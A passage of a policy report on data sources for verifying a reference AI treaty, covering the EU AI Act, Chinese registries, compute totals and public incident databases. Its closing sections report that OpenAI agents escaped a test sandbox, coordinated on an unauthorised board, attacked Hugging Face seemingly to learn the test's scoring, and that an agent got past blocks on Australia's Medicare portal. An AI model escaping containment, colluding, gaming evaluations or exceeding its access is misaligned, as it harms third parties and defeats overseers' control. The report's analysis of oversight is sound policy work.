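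California's hearings raised the problem of auditors depending on the labs' goodwill. Under the AI Act, the Commission chooses the experts, and it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

An evaluation can establish what a model is able to do, but it is a poor way to establish how large the training run was. Training compute depends on how many parameters the model has and how much data the developer put through it during training, and the weights show only the number of parameters. For the amount of data, evaluators would have to rely on the developer's logs.

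Accounts differ on whether officials can visit a developer or question its staff. The law firm Orrick (2024) read the original Act as giving the Commission no direct power to conduct interviews or inspections, unlike the EU's laws on digital markets and services. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations. The difference is probably due to Article 75a, which was added after Orrick's analysis. According to Mondaq, the article allows interviews and inspections of premises, but only for AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model. The power doesn't cover models themselves, so it would be a weak basis for inspecting a training site.

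A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if it finds at first sight that the developer has broken the law.

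### The first requests for information

The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August 2026, though published accounts differ on the day. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late for the first requests, because Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) and Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) had reported them by 26 August.

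Mätzler also reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title has caused some confusion because, as Mondaq explains, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system. Requests about models fall under Article 91, which doesn't distinguish simple requests from other kinds. The Commission's version of the article, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, states that the developer "shall supply the information requested", so the recipients had to answer. In practice, the Commission may be more lenient than the text. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request if the first went unanswered, and that a company would risk a fine only after that.

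The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv and Mondaq apply that number to the copyright questions alone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Her figures fit the Commission's total better than a count of more than 30 for copyright alone.

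The safety questions covered how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or AI. They also covered how much access developers give outside evaluators, what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

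None of the reported questions concerned training compute or planned runs. Answers about physical security might incidentally reveal where a developer keeps its most valuable models.

Virkkunen confirmed to TVN24 that Chinese developers were among the recipients, and Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* reports that several Chinese companies received binding requests. The Commission has not named them or disclosed whether they had to answer the safety questions or only the copyright questions. The difference matters greatly for verification because a summary of training data reveals little about the size of a training run.

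On 11 October 2026 the news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing responses from more than 30 companies. If so, nearly every recipient had answered, probably including some of the Chinese ones. That would be an important precedent, because the American sources provide no comparable way to question a laboratory in China.

### Serious incidents and the Code of Practice

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies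 only to developers of models with systemic risk.

In the 2025 text, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm, and the clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
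| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The code's definition includes serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, which California's probably doesn't. It therefore seems to cover last summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI notified the EU of that attack under the Act, according to Euractiv. But the agents broke out during a test, and legal experts dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

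The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, as SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* sets out. A developer can therefore argue that the law does not cover an accident with an unreleased model. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the duty to notify before a run has reached the threshold would make little sense if the law had no force before release. Her reading would be much better for a verifier, because under the developers' reading the Commission would have no right to hear about the most serious incidents until the model was on the market.

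The Commission claims on its help site that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the code. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta publicly refused to sign any of the code. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included no Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek, though any of them could have signed since.

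Companies that haven't signed the code must still report serious incidents and show in some other way that they comply, but they haven't committed to the code's deadlines. A Chinese developer that hasn't signed could wait several weeks to report an incident, and the Commission would have to argue about whether the delay was "undue".

### How the AI Act does on the five tests

The Act has the strongest legal mandate of any source so far. It requires developers to report the central fact without being asked, and it lets the Commission demand the rest. In March, before the Commission had enforcement powers, an official told Bertuzzi (2026) that some smaller developers were forthcoming but the larger ones hesitated to share information. The Commission can ask only for what it needs to check compliance with the Act, so it could not use Article 91 to compile an inventory of chips for a treaty.

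The office is also small. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández counted 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety, and Fortune reported in July that another 38 people were joining. The office still prefers informal technical discussions with developers and uses its formal powers when those discussions fail.

The Act's coverage is broader than that of American law but still falls well short of what treaty verification would need. The Act applies to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. It also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some open-source models are exempt from parts of the documentation duty, but Arab48 notes that models with systemic risk are not. A Chinese company that offers such a model in Europe therefore has the same duties as OpenAI.

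The Act does not cover a model sold only in China, however large it is. It may well not cover a model that never leaves the company that trained it either. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points to Recital 97, which exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

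A developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and use it only to write the code for its successor. The developer could claim that this use is an internal process, and the Commission could reply that a model which builds the company's products is essential to them. Both readings seem arguable, and a developer that relied on the first would not have notified anyone before the dispute began.

The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research (text in ETO AGORA) and AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that wanted to break the reference agreement would probably use these kinds of models or systems to do it. The EU's records would therefore be fairly good for identifying which commercial models exist, but quite bad for detecting a secret programme.

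The Act is a more durable source than any American one. The regulation binds all 27 member states, and repealing it would take a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states' governments, so no single election can end it. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the Commission's current text shows no changes to the articles on notification, information requests and evaluations.

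The data could still lose some of their value. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, smaller models would drop out of the record and later years would be harder to compare with earlier ones. A developer can also leave the EU market, and would then no longer have to notify the Commission of new models. A Chinese company with few European customers might prefer that to answering awkward questions.

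If developers follow the Commission's reading, the Commission would learn of most large runs before they began or while they were under way. Getting information beyond the notification takes longer. The first requests went out on 24 August, and the Commission was still reviewing the answers 48 days later. A developer with 100,000 H100s could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. Developers can also ask for more time to answer, and before fining a developer, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

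Confidentiality rules would make it difficult to share this information outside the EU. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries' regulators where necessary and in line with international agreements, if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The United States and China could each negotiate such an arrangement, but the reference agreement's joint secretariat could not use this provision as written because it would not be a national regulator. The EU could solve this by joining the treaty or concluding a separate agreement with the secretariat, since the EU's agreements bind its institutions.

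Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, according to SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. This is sensible for trade secrets but makes verification harder, because an AI secretariat would want to compare a state's new declarations with its earlier ones, as the IAEA can. Any agreement with the EU would have to make long-term comparison one of the purposes for which the Commission keeps the data.

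The Act would provide a more independent cross-check than the American sources because the EU is not a party to the reference agreement, so neither the United States nor China controls what the Commission receives. If a company had notified the Commission of a large training run that China did not declare, the United States would have good reason to ask questions, and China could check American companies the same way. But both records would originate with the company. A developer that lied to its own government, or on that government's behalf, could give the Commission the same false information, though it would risk a fine based on its worldwide turnover.

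The AI Office has some sources that don't depend on the developer's management. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, and its scientific panel can raise alerts. An engineer could use the whistleblower channel to report a training run that no developer had declared.

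## China and South Korea: government filings outside the West

The European Commission can question a Chinese developer only about models that reach the European market. Chinese regulators have much fuller records, because companies have had to file their algorithms since 2022 and their generative AI services since 2023. The regulators publish part of each record, so anyone abroad can read a list of Chinese AI developers compiled under Chinese law. But the filings reflect the system's purpose, which is to control what Chinese users see.

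### Two registries

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs both registries. The older one dates from March 2022, when rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. These rules cover services such as news feeds, search rankings and systems that dispatch workers, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). A company must file its algorithm and assess its security if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In August 2022, the CAC published the first 30 entries, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (generated text, images, audio and video) extended the duty to companies that supply such technology to other businesses.

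The second registry comes from interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. A company must file its service if it offers the Chinese public a model it trained itself, or if it runs someone else's unfiled open model on its own servers. If an app only calls a filed model over the internet, its owner registers the app with a local office. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* explains that a filing normally describes where the model came from, its training data, what it can do, and how the company controls content and risk. Generative AI products also need an entry in the algorithm registry, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

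The CAC published its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), on 20 November. It covers September and October. Earlier totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Mondaq, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps registered |
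|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. As ABC Color points out, these totals are not counts of Chinese models or companies. According to official data cited in *陸AI大模型突破1500個居全球第一 用戶逾6億人...普及率42.8％* (魏, 2026), there are more than 1,500 large Chinese models, about twice the number of services filed by the end of 2025. The algorithm registry is larger because one company may file many separate functions. Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry* counted 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025.

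### What Baidu's entry reveals

Baidu's Ernie, one of China's first chatbots, appears in an algorithm list from September 2023 that ChinaZ's *网信办公布第二批深度合成服务算法备案信息* (2023) reprinted. Apart from its position on the list, the entry consists of six fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Ernie large model algorithm |
| Role | Service provider |
| Company | Beijing Baidu Netcom Science and Technology |
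| Products | Ernie Bot app and website |
| Main use | Answering users' questions in text or other media, taking account of context |
| Filing number | 110108645502801230035 |

An outside reader can learn from the filing which legal entity is responsible for Ernie, how it reaches the public and roughly what it does. The filing number adds a little information, since its first six digits are the official code for Haidian, the Beijing district where Baidu has its headquarters. The next entry covers a second Ernie algorithm, which Baidu supplies to business customers.

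The entry omits the version number, parameter count, training date, data centre, chips and training compute. A verifier could not tell from it whether Baidu had used 10^23 FLOP or a thousand times more.

Later versions of a model may not appear in the filings at all. In September 2026, a filing number for Alibaba's Qwen ending in 20230901 was added to Chinese iPhones, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026). The digits look like the date 1 September 2023, and Alibaba has released several generations of Qwen since then. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* examined more than 6,000 records from the two registries and found that most updates are invisible. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry. The CAC's notice is consistent with this, since it records a change to only one filed generative AI service in September and October 2026.

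The rules don't specify how much retraining makes a filed model count as new. A developer could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train the next version of a filed chatbot without a new entry appearing.

The filing system does not cover models that are never released to the public, because the interim measures exempt research and applications that a company does not offer to people in mainland China. Qian adds that the registries omit military research and Chinese companies' operations abroad. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a draft on research ethics from August 2025 would require expert review of some AI research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems. The draft selects projects by subject, so a training run would not need review just because it was very large.

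### An export rule with a familiar threshold

A proposed export rule comes closer to what a verifier needs. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026), the draft would cover a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model used at least 10^26 operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or has a world-leading level of ability.

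The first condition uses the same number as California's law and the lapsed federal rule. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the draft more narrowly, saying the parameter test applies only to models trained on "important data", data whose leak could harm national security or public safety. The law firm treats such data as a separate ground for control. If the firm's reading is right, many Chinese developers will have to know how much compute they used before they send a model abroad.

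The list is still a draft, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect the same day. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no earlier revision of the list came with such a register, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, then released models openly and licensed them abroad, according to state media cited in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*.

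The form's main items are the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Training compute is not among them. The exporter decides whether it needs to register. Under the draft, foreign customers can use a restricted model over the internet without the developer exporting any technology, according to the Commerce Ministry's answers in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A developer that keeps its weights in China can therefore sell access worldwide without registering.

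### What 788 EFLOPS amounts to

China publishes totals for its national computing capacity. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports an official figure of 788 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2025, where one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. Independent analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their 8-bit performance, so the official figure must be converted before it can be compared with their estimates.

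An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 2 × 10^15 in 8-bit. A 16-bit total of 7.88 × 10^20 operations a second is therefore equivalent to 788,000 H100s. The count is the same in 8-bit arithmetic if every Chinese chip also doubles its speed. If none of them speeds up, the 8-bit total is still 7.88 × 10^20, which is equivalent to 394,000 H100s.

The result could be lower still. Chip makers often advertise a peak speed that assumes the chip can skip half of the calculations, which doubles the stated speed. If data centres added up those advertised speeds, the range falls to between 197,000 and 394,000. The official total could therefore represent anywhere from about 200,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents, even if all the chips are switched on and the count is honest.

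魏 reports a later official total of more than 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025 but does not state its numerical precision. If this is also a 16-bit figure, capacity doubled in half a year, although the market research firm IDC had forecast only 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. If it is an 8-bit figure, it equals about 795 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, and capacity hardly grew. A change in what officials counted would also explain the jump.

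Tao compares the June figure with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that China has about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 70 per cent. These percentages give some indication of the balance between the two countries, but a percentage cannot confirm an absolute total unless both use the same definition of which chips count.

Even a fairly accurate total would be too coarse for treaty verification. Suppose China had 788,000 H100-equivalents and the official number was only 5 per cent too low. The uncounted 39,000 or so, running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks. A verifier needs the number of chips at each site, so that inspectors can count them.

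### Four hours to report a cyber incident

China has shorter deadlines for reporting incidents than California or the EU. Under CAC measures from September 2025, most network operators must report a cybersecurity incident of "relatively major" severity or worse to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. A company that runs an AI service online is a network operator, so the duty applies to a hack of its systems. Government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure come under separate provisions.

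A guide from China's cybersecurity standards committee, published the same month, specifically covers generative AI. According to Mondaq, it sorts incidents into four levels, with large data leaks and serious violations of "core socialist values" in the upper three. The provider should report these immediately if they happen five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or may harm society. As a practice guide, it probably has less legal force than the CAC's measures.

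It is doubtful that either text would have covered last summer's attack on Hugging Face if the agents had been Chinese. The guide's triggers are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults the Party than an agent that escapes from a test. The victim would probably have had to report the break-in within four hours. The developer's duty to report is less clear, because its networks were not attacked and the model was in testing rather than in public use.

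### South Korea, India and the Gulf

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, as Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (January 2026) records. Its safety duties apply to the most advanced systems, and the government's decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of those systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign providers without an office in South Korea must appoint a representative there, and this requirement could apply to some Chinese companies.

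The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but it can fine a developer at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000. That is about 0.014 per cent of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, which would take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, assuming $2 per chip-hour. When the law took effect, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. For the purposes of the reference agreement, the Act resembles California's SB 53 more than the EU's AI Act because it does not require notice of a planned training run.

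India's national AI guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary. For the Gulf, the most useful records may be those held by the US government. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved large chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, with security and reporting conditions. The reports would go to the US government, and China would have no reason to trust them.

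### What another government could rely on

China's filing rules have a strong legal mandate. In April 2026 the CAC began a national enforcement campaign that targeted failure to file, among other violations. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, though that number includes every kind of violation. Companies also have a financial reason to comply. Qian found that dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each completed filing. The list of public services is therefore more likely to contain trivial models than to omit a major commercial one. However, the mandate covers few of the facts that the reference agreement needs, and Korea's ministry can barely punish a developer that withholds them.

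China's registries cover Chinese developers far better than any American or European source. They include companies that sell nothing in Europe, state-owned firms such as China Telecom, and foreign companies such as Apple and Tesla. An American official could start with them to find out whom to ask about large training runs in China. But like the EU's records, they don't cover military and internal models.

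It is harder to judge whether these sources will last. The Chinese system has grown steadily since 2022, no election threatens it, and the government is speeding up work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree's July 2026 issue. The data the government publishes is less secure, because officials can stop publishing it at any time. In August 2023 China's statistics bureau suspended its youth unemployment rate after a run of record highs, then resumed it five months later with a new definition. The capacity totals may already have a similar problem. Export registration will last only until the revised list takes effect, when licences should replace part of it.

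The registries are too slow to warn anyone of a training run, because a developer can submit a model only after finishing it. Qian puts the usual wait after that at two to five months. Beijing officials say they have cut their average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The CAC then took between 20 and 80 days to publish the filings completed in September and October. A new model would therefore appear about three to eight months after its developer finished it. Some models take longer. 聯合新聞網's *蘋果AI進入大陸有譜？* reports that Apple Intelligence completed its filing on 8 July 2026, but the filing number seems to contain the date 16 June 2025, more than a year earlier.

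Outsiders can cross-check a few details. Apps must display the name and number of the filed model they use, so anyone with a Chinese phone can compare an app with the list. The iPhone filing numbers, which came from a different ministry's records, also matched. These checks confirm facts that nobody has much reason to hide, and both ministries answer to the government under examination. A foreign party cannot see the unpublished part of a filing, question the company or visit its data centres. Independent tests of open-weight models and satellite counts of data centres provide some of the missing facts.

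### Beijing's position on sharing

China's Commerce Ministry supports talks on AI in general terms. In its answers on the export list, it said that China wants dialogue with other countries, based on mutual respect and equality, to jointly address the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. It also promised easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement governments signed in Shanghai in July 2026. The ministry said the purpose of export registration is to understand demand and prevent risks, which is a domestic purpose, and it did not offer to show the register to anyone else.

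Chinese legal commentary suggests companies see foreign disclosure as a strategic risk. Zhang (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, tried to explain why no major Chinese model developer had signed the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had joined. Zhang thinks developers fear that Beijing may tighten its controls on exporting weights if they sign and promote their open models in Europe, and that European regulators may examine them case by case if they stay out. This is one lawyer's reading, and it concerns content labels, which are much less sensitive than the location of chips.

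China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the European Commission counts as such a body, the Chinese developers that received its requests in August had to get Beijing's approval or answer using data held abroad. The same law lets Chinese authorities handle foreign requests under treaties that China has joined, so the reference agreement could itself authorise the transfer of data.

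## Public databases of AI incidents

Companies' accident reports to regulators are mostly confidential, but several public databases collect what journalists, researchers and victims publish about AI accidents. These databases define an AI incident, roughly, as an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A verifier could search them for an accident involving an undeclared powerful model.

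### How an event becomes an entry

| Database | How incidents are found | Who decides what counts | How entries are sorted | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article | Human editors | By developer, deployer and harmed party | Numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026 |
| AIAAIC repository | Anyone can submit a report | Human reviewers | By country, sector, technology, purpose and issue | 905 in May 2024, at least about 1,200 in September 2026 |
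| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software collects news articles | A language model | As incident or hazard, and by type of harm | About 17,600 in mid-September 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | It takes the AIID's entries | The AIID's editors | By 24 types of risk, using a language model | Follows the AIID |

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by the middle of that year, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across. The editors accept alleged harms and near misses, so an entry may describe an allegation that no one has proved.

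The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, compiles its monitor from news articles rather than submissions. Software groups articles about the same event, and a language model labels each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and the model seems to apply this label broadly. For example, in September 2026 the monitor had an entry for a warning by China's minister of state security about AI threats.

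AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers disputes as well as incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives the example of an entry on OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. The entry concerns the source of the training data, not the amount of compute.

The databases overlap heavily. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD records in September and found 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC supplied 2,872 of these. The AIID had fewer than 1,707 entries at the time, so AIAAIC must have added roughly 1,200 that the AIID lacked. The OECD monitor supplied the other 6,129, about a third of its entries. Most of the monitor's other entries were hazards, duplicates or reports in which the researchers found no harm caused by AI.

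Even careful people classify incidents differently. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently coded incidents involving children. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.73 on the category of harm, 0.67 on what had gone wrong and 0.58 on whether to flag a credible worst case, all below the usual threshold of 0.8 for firm conclusions. They agreed least about causes and severity, which a verifier would care about most.

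### What the databases leave out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it becomes a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise that AI caused it. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses multiply, so if 80 per cent of events passed each filter, about a quarter would reach the database, and if half passed each one, only 1 in 64 would.

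A hidden training run does not meet the first criterion for inclusion in these databases because it harms nobody. The OECD's definition of a hazard might cover a secret run, but a journalist would have to discover it first.

Agarwal and Nene studied who submits the incidents that get into these databases, using the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the 905 in AIAAIC that were available on 5 May 2024. Seven submitters had supplied over 70 per cent of the AIID's incidents, and one person had supplied 23 per cent. One of the seven is "Anonymous", which may stand for many people, and another is AIAAIC itself. The person with 23 per cent is Daniel Atherton, whom the AIID lists as its lead editor. The concentration therefore partly reflects his editorial work, but it also means that the AIID's contents depend a lot on where he looks.

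*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. An earlier roundup by Atherton gives 108 for November to January. The later count is 37 per cent higher, but many of the new entries describe older events, so the increase does not show that incidents became more frequent. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton had searched its local press. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A similar search of the Chinese press could easily produce a cluster for China.

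Without such searches, the databases mostly reflect English-language news. Agarwal and Nene list eight outlets as the AIID's top sources, all of them American or British. In AIAAIC, which records countries, 47 per cent of incidents were in the United States alone and 6 per cent in China.

Allmendinger and colleagues also warn that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, a limitation of their data that they do not measure. They compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to see whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI went on to cause. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed, and companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents in their filings. A verifier could therefore learn little by reading the filings instead of the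 databases.

The number of recorded incidents can also rise while the rate of harm falls. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among American users or failed to discourage it. The AIID had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD monitor had 8 and 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

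They then estimated the true numbers from OpenAI's published figures and surveys of chatbot use. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought help with such thoughts rose from 4 million to 12 million. The estimated harmful share therefore fell from 60 per cent to 33 per cent. This estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Still, someone who looked only at the number of entries would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

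### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two incidents from 2026 show how long the facts take to reach the databases. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking abilities. Most of the dates below come from the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026).

| Date | Event |
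|---|---|
| Early July | The agents get past the limits of their test environment and reach the internet |
| 9–13 July | They create nearly a million shortened links for the attack and try to read Hugging Face's private messages |
| 11–13 July | They break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that the agents were probably its own |
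| 21 July | OpenAI announces this |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports |
| 25 September | Researchers at Parse publish a technical reconstruction |

Hugging Face first blamed the intrusion on unknown AI agents, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face therefore went public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

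METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. METR also studied the agents' reasoning, which would be very hard to do without the developer's records. This matters to a verifier because the most detailed outside investigation of the year probably depended on the cooperation of the company it was investigating.

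The AI Incident Database (AIID) had an entry by 24 July, when a search index stored the entry's machine-translated Japanese version, *OpenAIのモデルがサイバーセキュリティ評価中にハグ顔制作インフラを侵害したと報じられる* (2026). The editors have kept adding to the entry, which now lists 12 reports, including Parse's but not METR's or Redwood's.

The OECD monitor has at least six entries that involve the break-in:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement.
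- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, which places the attack on 11 to 13 July.
- OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dated 26 July, which places it on 22 July.
- OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), dated 28 July, which adds a victim at a second company.
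- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), dated 6 August, which says the agents had coordinated for months.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), dated 6 September, which combines the break-in with a separate takeover of a German programming site.

The date of 22 July is wrong. Outlets such as Deutsche Welle (Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*) reported OpenAI's announcement that day, and the language model that wrote the summary may have used the date of the news reports by mistake.

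Some of the duplication comes from the monitor's design. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat a later article about the same event as a new event. That could explain the entries from August and September, but not those of 25 and 26 July, which are only a day apart. A government that counted entries without reading them could have concluded that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face six times.

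### The Medicare portal

The second incident began earlier but took longer to become public. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*. Australian officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

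OpenAI told the Australian government about the access on 10 September, 84 days after it happened and seven weeks into the public dispute over Hugging Face. In 84 days, a developer with 100,000 H100s running in 16-bit arithmetic could complete two training runs of 10^26 FLOP and nearly finish a third.

The incident is number 1707 in the AIID. The numbering stood at 1618 at the end of July and had reached 1828 by mid-November, which at a steady pace would date this entry to around 14 September. The editors add entries unevenly, so they may have created it some weeks later, but they are unlikely to have done so before OpenAI's notice. The estimated delay between the event and the entry is therefore about three months or more.

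The AIID correctly lists the Medicare incident under 18 June. A chart of incidents by date drawn today would therefore show it in June, when nobody outside OpenAI could have known about it, making the database look faster than it was. To measure how quickly the database gives warning, a verifier would need the date each entry was created.

The delay was not unusual. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of the harm and the date under which a database listed it, among incidents for which they knew both dates. The gap was 485 days or more for a quarter of these incidents.

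### What a verifier can learn from an incident

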